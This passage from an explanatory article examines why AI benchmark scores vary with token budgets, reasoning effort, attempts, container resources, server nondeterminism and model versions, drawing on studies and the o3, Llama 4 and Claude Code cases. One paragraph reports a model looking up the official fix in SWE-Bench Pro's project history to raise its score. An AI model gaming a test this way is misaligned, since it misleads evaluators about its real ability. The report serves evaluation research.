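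The Terminal-Bench gain of 1.3 points looks reassuringly small mainly because the starting budget was already generous. The benchmark limits time rather than tokens, with limits from ten minutes to 3.3 hours and a median of 15 minutes. McFadyen and colleagues estimated that these limits correspond to 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens, so the gain they measured came from extending the budget by only about a third. AISI's own summary, *More compute, more capability*, covers a wider range and reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

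### Why a small budget costs newer models more

AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, across its own cybersecurity tasks and a set of software tasks from the evaluation group METR. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week of work, so a token cap cuts off the longest tasks first.

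Whether a token cap lowers a model's score depends on whether the model could have finished the tasks that the cap cuts short. Suppose a test has five short tasks that need under a million tokens each and five long ones that need ten million each. An older model can solve four of the short tasks and none of the long ones, and a newer model can solve all ten. With a cap of a million tokens per task, they score 40% and 50%. With a cap of ten million, they score 40% and 100%. The lower cap doesn't change the older model's score, but it reduces the gap between the two models from 60 percentage points to 10.

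On Terminal-Bench, FrontierMath and the set of 71 cybersecurity tasks, newer models scored clearly higher than older ones at the largest token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues attributed most of the improvement to the models solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. Token savings were less regular, and were not significant on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models also tended to begin succeeding at lower token counts.

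Small budgets can also distort estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI estimates the length of cybersecurity task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best recent models, that length was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend among leading models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. In one simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, no model AISI tested succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

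The pattern has exceptions. On HealthBench, newer models scored barely higher than older ones at any budget, and AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test.

### When the curve goes flat

When a score stops rising as the token budget grows, the model may have reached its limit, or the runs may have ended before using the whole budget. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when a second model judged that three or more submissions in a row were equivalent. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, this rule ended more than 90% of the unsolved runs. Most of the failures never came near the token cap, so raising it could not have changed the result, though a harness that pushed the model towards a new approach might have. On Terminal-Bench, where more than a third of unsolved runs used all their tokens, all six models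 were still improving at the cap.

Agents also often stop before their time runs out. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 665 runs of seven models on research-engineering tasks with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of the runs the agent quit early, typically after about a third of its time. It tended to quit just after submitting work, whether or not that work had improved its score. Other runs of the same model on the same task, with about the same score at that point, gained another 4.8 points on average by the deadline.

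Zheng and colleagues calculated that runs ending early caused 28% of the flattening late in the average curve. Early stopping also changed the ranking, because the two models that stopped earliest made the least progress per hour of budget but the most per hour worked. Restarting a run whenever the agent quit added 4.4 points within the same budget. A reader who saw only the original curve would have mistaken some of the effect of stopping early for a limit on ability.

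Curves can also be flat because the model already gets the highest possible score. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 at all five effort levels on two programming tasks, and on each task the score was the same at every level. On one task, every level initially scored 29 out of 31 operations, but both failures were caused by faults in the researchers' checker, and every level scored 31 once they fixed it. The highest effort level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest on that task.

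### More answers in the same run

In the AISI study, letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores on all five benchmarks, even HealthBench, where a larger token budget made almost no difference. The table gives the rise in percentage points from the first submission to the best score reached.

| Benchmark | Not told if right | Told if right |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
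| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The effect was much larger on the exam, probably because models had no tools to test their answers there, and feedback let them rule out wrong ones. Models kept improving for 12 or 13 submissions on the exam, compared with three or four on SWE-Bench Pro. The researchers had removed the exam's multiple-choice questions, which a model could have solved by trying each option. On Terminal-Bench, the model can run its own code, so it already has some idea of whether it has succeeded.

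Whether a customer could get the higher figure depends on the job. A programmer with a good set of tests can tell the model that its code fails, but someone who asks a question that needs expert knowledge usually doesn't know the answer, so they can't tell the model that it is wrong.

Even the scores in the middle column are somewhat generous, because a run counts as solved if any submission was right, although the model didn't know which one that was. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in these runs, solve rates fell on most of the benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

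### The arithmetic of separate attempts

Suppose a model solves a certain task 30% of the time. It fails one attempt with probability 0.7 and five independent attempts with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. It therefore succeeds at least once in five attempts 83% of the time. In general, for a task with success probability p,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A tester doesn't know p and has to estimate the figure from a limited number of attempts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) sets out the usual method. With C successes in N attempts, it takes every possible set of k attempts and counts the share that contains at least one success:

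$$1-\binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds can be estimated by counting. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 21 of those contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)⁵, gives 83% if p, the true success rate, is taken to be the observed 30%. The estimates differ because three successes in ten do not establish that p is exactly 0.3. Averaged over many repetitions of the experiment, the counting method gives the right answer, while the simpler formula gives one that is too low.

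The formula applies to a single task and can be badly wrong when used on a benchmark's average score. If a model always solves three tasks out of ten and never solves the other seven, its average is also 30%, but five attempts still solve only three tasks. Real benchmarks fall between this case and one where every task is equally hard. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) gave models eight attempts at each of 45 auditing tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of the time on a single attempt. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have passed at least once in eight attempts on more than 99.9% of the tasks, and passed all eight times on 5%. The actual figures were 87% and 44%, because some tasks were much harder for the model than others.

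The figures 87%, 69% and 44% all correctly describe the same runs. An audit firm that has to rely on the work without checking it would care most about the 44%. The 87% is useful only to someone who can recognise the good attempt among the eight, so pass@k overstates what a customer gets when nobody can easily check the answers.

Extra attempts also give the grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. If a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers, ten wrong attempts at a task have a 40% chance of producing at least one false pass. McFadyen and colleagues checked for this on Humanity's Last Exam, where a language model did the grading, and found that it accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers. At that rate, ten attempts would add at most half a percentage point to the score.

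They then compared using a fixed number of tokens in one long run with splitting them across ten short runs, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. Splitting raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where they graded answers as pass or fail for this comparison. The gain was only 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and 6 on Terminal-Bench. Splitting hurts performance on work that builds up step by step when each run is too short to finish it. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs on both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench.

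### Does higher reasoning effort raise accuracy?

Changing the reasoning effort usually changes the score on questions that a model answers in one reply, but does so less dependably when the model works as an agent. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) varied the effort level of eight models on four benchmarks while keeping the tasks, prompts and harness the same. AIME is a mathematics competition, and xhigh is the highest level they tried on the models shown here. GPT-5.6 Luna is a cheaper relative of GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores are percentages.

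| Model and benchmark | none | low | medium | high | xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, AIME 2026 | 25.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AIME 2026 | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPQA Diamond | 82.4 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
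| Claude Sonnet 5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 75.3 | 57.3 | 64.0 | 70.8 | 75.3 |

On AIME, Luna gained 21 points between low and xhigh reasoning effort, while Sol gained three because its score was already near the maximum at low effort. An unstated effort level can therefore make a large difference to one model's score and very little to another's on the same test.

Claude Sonnet 5 did as well on Terminal-Bench with reasoning off as at the highest reasoning level, and 18 points better than at the low level. GPT-6 Astra also did better on ARC-AGI-3 with reasoning off than at the low level when run in the standard harness. An agent without private reasoning can make up for it by taking more steps. Luna averaged 21.5 requests with reasoning off and 5.4 at the low level on tasks it solved at every level.

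The small reversals in the table deserve less attention because they may be due to chance. Sol solved 76 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh, gaining five and losing eight. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per effort level, and a model will also gain and lose some tasks when it repeats a test at the same level. They also looked at another coding benchmark with four runs per task, where a task counted as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. Claude Sonnet 5 still gained seven tasks and lost twelve from high to xhigh. But such losses occurred about as often as chance would predict, and Sun and colleagues don't claim that extra effort makes a model worse at particular tasks.

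More effort can also raise a score because the model looks up the answer more often. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the project history inside the container sometimes includes the official fix. Sol looked it up on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at xhigh, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol scored 59.1% at both levels. These results come from 44 tasks and have wide margins of error. Some other models still improved with effort in the corrected version, including Kimi K3, which rose from 54.5% at low effort to 70.5% at its highest level.

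A budget can also hide the benefit of more reasoning effort. On the same benchmark, a run that cost more than $5 counted as a failure even if the repair worked. Longer reasoning makes a run cost more, so part of a drop in scores at high effort may be due to the limit rather than worse reasoning.

Other results are just as mixed. On GDPval-AA v2, which rates models on the Elo scale used in chess, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a 407-point spread across Claude Opus 5's effort levels. Under the standard Elo formula, the higher-rated side of a gap that size would win about 91% of head-to-head comparisons. The model used about eight times as many output tokens at max effort as at low. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, GPT Sol rose from 59.5% at low effort to 74.0% at high, while a Gemini model fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. The test has 200 questions, so chance alone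 would not easily explain the fall.

*Reveree* (2026), a test of reverse-engineering finished programs, reports that Claude Opus's score fell from 0.517 at low effort to 0.483 and then 0.448. These scores exactly match 15, 14 and 13 successes out of 29, so the apparent trend may reflect a difference of only one task at each step.

Sun and colleagues also compared the effects of higher effort and a second attempt. They took existing results from the coding benchmark, which had four runs per task, and allowed one retry after a failure. With two attempts at low effort, Sol solved 59.6% of tasks at an average cost of $1.69 per task. It solved 76.8% with one attempt at low and a retry at xhigh ($3.80), and 79.9% with two at xhigh ($6.04). Here, a second attempt at low effort did not match the gain from higher effort, but starting at low and retrying at xhigh came within about three points of the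 best result for 63% of the price. All three policies need a reliable way to tell that the first attempt has failed.

### What a score can mean when its budget is unstated

Readers often have to interpret a score without knowing these settings. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources for the benchmarks in their study, including papers, developers' announcements and leaderboards. The token budget was missing from 69% of them, the time limit from 77% and the number of attempts per task from 56%.

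If the tester used one attempt and a small budget, and the score was still rising with budget when the runs stopped, the reported score is a lower bound on what the model can do. Customers who spend more may get better results, and so may someone trying to misuse the model. AISI worries about this because a safety test with too small a budget could miss a dangerous ability.

A score is closer to a best case if the tester used a very large token budget, took the best result from several effort levels, or let the model retry until an answer key accepted its work. A customer who makes one attempt at the default setting should expect worse results. If scores barely change across the range of token budgets that customers use, as on HealthBench, an undisclosed budget hardly matters. But without the budget, a reader cannot tell which of these situations applies, or whether the same one applies to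 two models in the same table.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers publish the score as a curve over a wide range of budgets, state the rules on submissions and feedback, and compare models at matched budgets. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown also argues for curves instead of single numbers in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*.

A curve has its own sampling error, and readers who pick the most attractive point on it are likely to pick one that looks good partly by chance. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) calculates how many generated answers a simple design needs to guard against this. For a 100-question test in which a checker picks the best of up to 64 answers, it takes 192,000 to guarantee every point on the curve to within about 3 percentage points. The paper shows that cleverer sampling can reduce this number. A rough curve needs far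 fewer answers, because a tester who records the token count at which each run succeeds can draw one from a single set of runs at the highest budget.

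## How much do machines, servers and chance add?

Two testers can use the same model, harness and budget and still get different scores. The agent works in a container on one company's machines and sends its requests to another company's servers, and the model may reply differently each time. The clearest evidence of the container's effect on scores comes from Anthropic's February 2026 experiment, *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*.

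### Six levels of memory and processor

Anthropic looked into this because its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of its tasks were crashing, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model.

Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task, but container software needs two numbers, a guaranteed allocation that it reserves in advance and a kill limit at which it shuts the container down. Suppose a task specifies 2 GB of memory. If both numbers are 2 GB, the software ends the run when a program briefly needs 2.1 GB, but with a kill limit of 6 GB the run continues. Anthropic had set the two numbers equal, while the leaderboard's container provider allowed short overruns.

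Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness at six resource levels, from strict enforcement of the specification to no cap. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the score rose by 6 percentage points.

Raising the resource limits to three times the specification reduced errors by 3.7 points, but the change in the score was within the noise (p = 0.40). Most of the runs that avoided an error this way failed anyway, because the agent had hit the memory limit while pursuing an approach that would not have worked. Removing the cap entirely reduced errors by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every run that avoided an error had passed, that would explain less than half of the rise. The rest came from agents succeeding with methods that the tighter limits had ruled out, such as installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

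In one task, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some agents begin by installing the usual Python data-science packages, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. Tight limits therefore favour economical methods, while generous limits favour agents that make good use of whatever is available. Both are reasonable to test, but scores obtained under different limits measure different things.

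The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, probably because repairing existing code takes less memory. Anthropic gave agents up to five times the baseline memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and scores rose by 1.54 points. Anthropic found that more memory raised scores across its own models, but it did not test other companies' models rigorously.

In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon's cloud division tested other companies' models. They ran 13 commercial models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with and without its memory and time limits. They put the typical gain from removing the limits at 5 to 10 points, but individual gains ranged from 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4 to 11.9 for GPT-5.2. With the limits, GPT-5.2 scored 62.7% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 63.6%. Without them, GPT-5.2 led by 74.6% to 66.3%. Each score has a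 margin of error of about 4 points, so the two models were tied with the limits, and GPT-5.2's lead without them is probably real. The researchers removed both limits together, so the results don't show how much each one mattered.

### Time limits on slow machines

A time limit measured by the clock also counts time the agent spends waiting. Gupta and colleagues found that slow replies, retries and software downloads used up time the agent needed for the task. Running several tasks on one machine made this worse, because they shared its network connection. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents that shared processors took 1.22 times as long. At that rate, 13 minutes of processing would take almost 16 minutes, which exceeds the median time limit of 15 minutes in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

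*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that timeouts caused more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and that part of the apparent harness effect came from speed. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus 2 under the normal time limits, but most of that gap disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long.

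Entrants don't always realise that changing the time limit changes the test. Terminal-Bench (2025) describes an entry from the company OpenBlock Labs that seemed to have taken first place on the leaderboard until the maintainers noticed it had altered the time limits. They believed the company had acted in good faith, and they clarified the rule.

### How Terminal-Bench now sets its limits

Terminal-Bench (2026) reported with its version 2.1 release that eight of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 had too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. Buchanan and colleagues, who audited the tasks, generally raised the limits that were too tight to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader needed. This ensures that the reference solution fits, but an agent may solve the task in a way that needs more resources.

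Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, uses Anthropic's method instead. Its maintainers ran the tasks with far more resources than they expected agents to need, then looked for a reasonable setting that would not affect the final scores. They raised processor and memory allowances and gave every task the same eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), written by one of the benchmark's reviewers, explains that agents had been failing some tasks in version 3.0 because the limits were too low to complete them. The maintainers require new runs for version 4.0 because changing the resources changes the test.

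Most of the remaining errors are refusals, where the model declines to do the task, and replies that exceed the output token limit. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes hit the output or time limit. The maintainers had not turned on a setting that allows replies of up to 128,000 tokens. They say it might have helped, so Sonnet 5's score may still be too low.

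### What to do with a crashed run

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 60 pass, 34 fail and 6 crash because of the machines. The score is 60% if the tester counts the crashes as failures and 63.8% (60/94) if the tester leaves them out. Gupta and colleagues count every crash as a failure, as does *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). *Accelerate Bench* (2026) excludes runs interrupted by outside API failures but keeps those in which the agent itself used up the memory. That seems fair, though Anthropic's experiment shows that the number of out-of-memory runs depends on how much memory the tester allows before a run is killed.

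Whether crashes are excluded or counted as failures matters more as they become more common. Buchanan and colleagues excluded infrastructure errors, which made up about 27% of the original attempts, when they analysed why agents failed. If half of the other attempts had passed, the score would be 50% with crashes excluded and 36.5% with them counted as failures.

Infrastructure can also help an agent. *Scientific Agents* (2026) discloses that its cloud provider reused containers without clearing installed packages or temporary files. A later run could have saved time by using the setup left by an earlier one. The researchers had not recorded which runs shared a container, so they could not tell how often this happened.

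### The same agent, run ten times

Scores also change when nothing goes wrong. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) in two harnesses, at two temperatures each. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 task runs. Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

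Those ranges compare the luckiest run with the unluckiest, so they overstate the typical error. The standard deviation between runs had a median of 1.5 points. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points, so two equally good agents could easily differ by 4 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a true improvement of 2 points takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting an improvement of 1 point takes 36.

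Scores vary more on smaller tests. If agents behaved the same way on 89 tasks as on 500, the standard deviation would be 1.5 × √(500/89), or about 3.6 points. But all three models are weaker than today's best, and scores can vary less when a model solves nearly every task.

It might seem that a tester could remove this variation by setting the temperature to zero. A language model gives each possible next token a probability p, and the temperature T changes these probabilities to

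$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. A temperature of 1 leaves those probabilities unchanged, and a temperature of 0.5 makes them 69% and 31%. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the more probable token, so the same request should always produce the same reply.

Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation between runs. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2025), the company Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to changes in how many customers' requests a server processes together. That number varies with demand, and it can change the order in which the server adds up numbers. The order matters because computers round as they go. If a computer kept only three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 would come to 1000, but 1000 + (4 + 4) would come to 1010. When two tokens are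 almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first.

Bjarnason and colleagues give an example from a task in Django, a web framework. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded.

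Software can make a model's replies repeatable, but doing so slows the server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with 61.5% in Thinking Machines Lab's demonstration. A company that serves paying customers has little reason to accept that slowdown. Setting the temperature to zero can also lower the score. The model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

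On a single long task, the differences can be much larger. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in business software, describes a task on which the same model scored from 0 to 0.679 out of 1, even though the researchers reset the software to the same state before each run.

### Faults at companies that host models

Many companies host and sell access to the same open-weight models. Epoch AI tested several of these models on GPQA Diamond through different hosting companies, averaging four runs and keeping everything else the same. Every model's score varied with the host, and Epoch AI considers the host the largest source of evaluation errors.

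Some hosts rejected requests because too many were arriving. Epoch AI retried each rejected question up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed. This rule suits a test of hosts, but it would understate a model's ability. For its own published scores, Epoch AI makes sure no errors remain, except in extreme cases.

Other faults are harder to notice. Some hosts returned empty or unfinished replies before the model had reached its token limit. Others enforced a lower limit than they advertised, even when the request specified a higher one. A reasoning model that runs out of tokens before stating its answer gets the question wrong, and the score alone doesn't show why. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b needed more than 32,000 tokens for some GPQA Diamond questions, and Epoch AI had to drop hosts that didn't allow that many.

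Epoch AI once tested a model through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, and one host, Amazon's Bedrock, did not receive the correct reasoning effort setting. The model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. A tester who saw only those results might have concluded that reasoning effort makes no difference on this benchmark.

Epoch AI published these results in December 2025, so the hosts may have fixed these particular faults since. But they were noticeably worse at serving a newer model than an established one, and independent testers are under the most pressure to publish just after a launch. In the scores, these faults can look the same as a host substituting a cheaper model, openly or not.

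### Why outside testers see more failures

A developer can reserve machines for its evaluations, exempt itself from request limits, and check its server logs to find out why a reply ended early. An outside tester usually shares servers with paying customers. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because replies slow down when traffic is heavy, though it has not measured the effect. An agent that makes 60 requests and waits an extra five seconds for each loses five minutes, a third of a 15-minute limit.

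Slow replies, rejected requests and unfinished answers nearly always lower a score. If an outsider gets a lower score than the developer reported, these service problems may be the cause, and the developer's figure may still be right.

These errors come on top of sampling error. If b is the amount by which the machines and servers shift a score, and ε is chance, the gap between two published scores is

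$$\text{published gap} = \text{true gap} + (b_1 - b_2) + (\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2)$$

Suppose two testers run the same model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, one with strict resource limits and the other with none. The true gap is zero, but Anthropic's experiment suggests that the difference in machines would add 6 points. If chance gives the gap a standard error of 2 points, the testers would usually find a gap between 2 and 10 points. More runs would not remove the 6 points, and spreading the runs over several days would reduce only the part that changes from day to day.

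Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points until the testers have documented and matched their configurations. It found a spread of just under 2 points across moderate resource levels, in addition to a sampling error that it puts at 1 to 2 points. Getting the sampling error that low requires many attempts at each task, so 3 points is too low a threshold for comparing two single runs. A smaller gap can be real if the machines match and both testers repeat the test often enough.

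The threshold applies to Anthropic's own claims too. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 that same month, it said the model had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Gupta and colleagues list the published scores as 65.4% for Opus 4.6 and 64.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, a gap of 0.7 points. Anthropic disclosed its resource settings, which Buchanan and colleagues record as a guaranteed allocation equal to the specification and a ceiling of three times that amount. But it had tested the OpenAI model in a different harness.

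## Is the model that was tested the one that users get?

Matching the harness, the budget and the machines does not help much if customers cannot get what the company tested. The company may have tested a different model from the one it released, or tested the released model at settings it does not sell. Or it may sell the same model and settings in a product with different defaults. Customers can usually change the defaults, but not which model or settings the company sells.

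### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said on a livestream that every model then available solved less than 2% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's advanced mathematics test. Chen said that o3 had solved over 25% internally "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a lot of computing power to answer. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI tested it within days and found that it solved about 10% of the problems.

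A gap of 15 points is about four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computing power, or that the questions might have been different. The November 2024 version of FrontierMath had 180 problems, and the version that Epoch AI used had 290.

The new questions probably account for only part of the gap. Solving 25% of 180 problems means solving 45. If the larger set kept all the old problems, a model that solved those 45 and none of the 110 new ones would still score 15.5%. (If Epoch AI had replaced some of the old problems, the score could be lower.)

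Computing power could account for more of the gap. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score for o3, which BusinessGhana describes as a lower bound that matches Epoch AI's figure. If both December scores came from the same model and the same questions, the way OpenAI ran the model raised the score by about 15 points, as much as the whole gap. The model and the questions could still have made a difference, because their effects could have cancelled each other out.

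Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* also acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see the problems and solutions except for a holdout set. Access alone is not evidence that the problems influenced o3's training, and Epoch AI did not list it among the possible reasons for the gap.

### What ARC Prize could add

ARC Prize tested o3 before and after its release on the same 100 semi-private puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an older benchmark in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) gives the pre-release results from December, and *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) gives the results for the released model.

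| Model | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% |
| o3 preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | medium effort | 53% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | low effort | 41% |

The first two rows isolate the effect of computing power, since the model and the puzzles stayed the same. Using about 172 times as much computing power raised the score by 12 points and the estimated cost per puzzle from $26 to $4,560.

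The 23-point drop from the second row to the third is harder to interpret. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, adapted for chat and other products. It also indicated that the released version did not offer the preview's level of computing. BusinessGhana quotes ARC Prize as saying every level on sale was smaller than the one it had tested. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, but said it had not directly trained the released model on them.

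The o3 preview was a different model from the one released, and it was tested at settings that users could not buy. The public record does not show how many points each difference accounted for. Finding out would require running the preview at the released model's settings, or the released model with the preview's computing power, and outsiders could do neither. The GPT-5.6 Sol score is a simpler case, since OpenAI attributed it to a reasoning level that was not commercially available for that model and did not mention a different model.

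Missing answers explain a little of the drop. At medium effort, the released o3 returned answers to only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%.

At high effort, the model answered only 37 puzzles and got 82% of those right. A tester who ignored the missing answers could have reported that the released o3 beat the preview's 75.7%. Counting the missing answers as wrong would have given a score of about 30%. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because too few answers had come back. It also found that earlier answers were more accurate than later ones, so the 37 were probably not a fair sample of the test.

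OpenAI's later explanation was consistent with ARC Prize's account. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said on a livestream that the company had optimised the production model for speed and real-world use, which might cause benchmark "disparities". BusinessGhana judged that OpenAI had not exactly lied, because Chen had mentioned compute settings and the December results included a lower score. However, the headline figure circulated without Chen's remark or the lower score.

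In *OpenAI's o3*, Crouse (2025) advised readers to check version numbers because both the model and the test had changed. This advice works for FrontierMath, whose versions carry dates, but it helped less with the model because OpenAI had used the name o3 for both the preview and the product.

### Meta's Llama 4

In the same month, Meta promoted its Llama 4 release with a score from an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that developers could not download. The score came from LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. BusinessGhana reports that Meta admitted the tested version differed from the one it gave developers.

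Meta's case is a clearer example than o3 of a tested model that differs from the one users get. Anyone who downloads a model's files can choose the harness, the budget and the machines, and can repeat the test as often as they like. But they would still not have the variant that Meta tested, so failing to reach the published score doesn't show how well they replicated the test.

Companies reasonably test many versions of a model before release, and a score for one of them is accurate if the label identifies the version. But people choosing a model will naturally assume that a score in a launch announcement describes the model being launched.

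### Claude Code in spring 2026

A customer's experience can also change while the model stays the same. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product. Developers who called the same models through the API were unaffected.

| Change | In effect | Models affected |
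|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write briefly | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's internal tests, the model was slightly less capable but much faster at medium effort on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change inside the product. Users could switch back with a command, but most kept the new default. Anthropic restored the old default after users said they would rather start with the more capable setting and lower it for simple tasks.

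Anthropic did not publish the effect on a benchmark. Terminal-Bench results from Sun and colleagues give a rough idea of how large it might be, with three later models scoring 7 to 10 points lower at medium effort than at high effort. Every Claude Code user in March could still have chosen high effort and had the performance measured at that setting, but most were not using it.

The bug came from an attempt to save time and money. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but it did so on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task was lost. The model still had a record of its actions but often not of the reasons for them, much like the models in ARC-AGI-3's official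 harness. The repeated deletions also kept the servers from reusing stored input, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

The last change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer and final replies to 100 words or fewer, unless a task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. Anthropic later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the company withdrew the instruction.

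A 3% drop on one evaluation out of several could be chance, although that is less likely because it appeared in two models. A drop of this size is also easy to miss. If scores varied between runs as much as Bjarnason and colleagues found, a 3-point drop between two single runs would be only about 1.4 standard errors.

### How users noticed, and how long it took

Most of the early evidence came from users, who said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, repeated itself, forgot what it was doing and chose odd tools. Some sent reports through the product's feedback command, and others posted specific examples online that Anthropic could reproduce.

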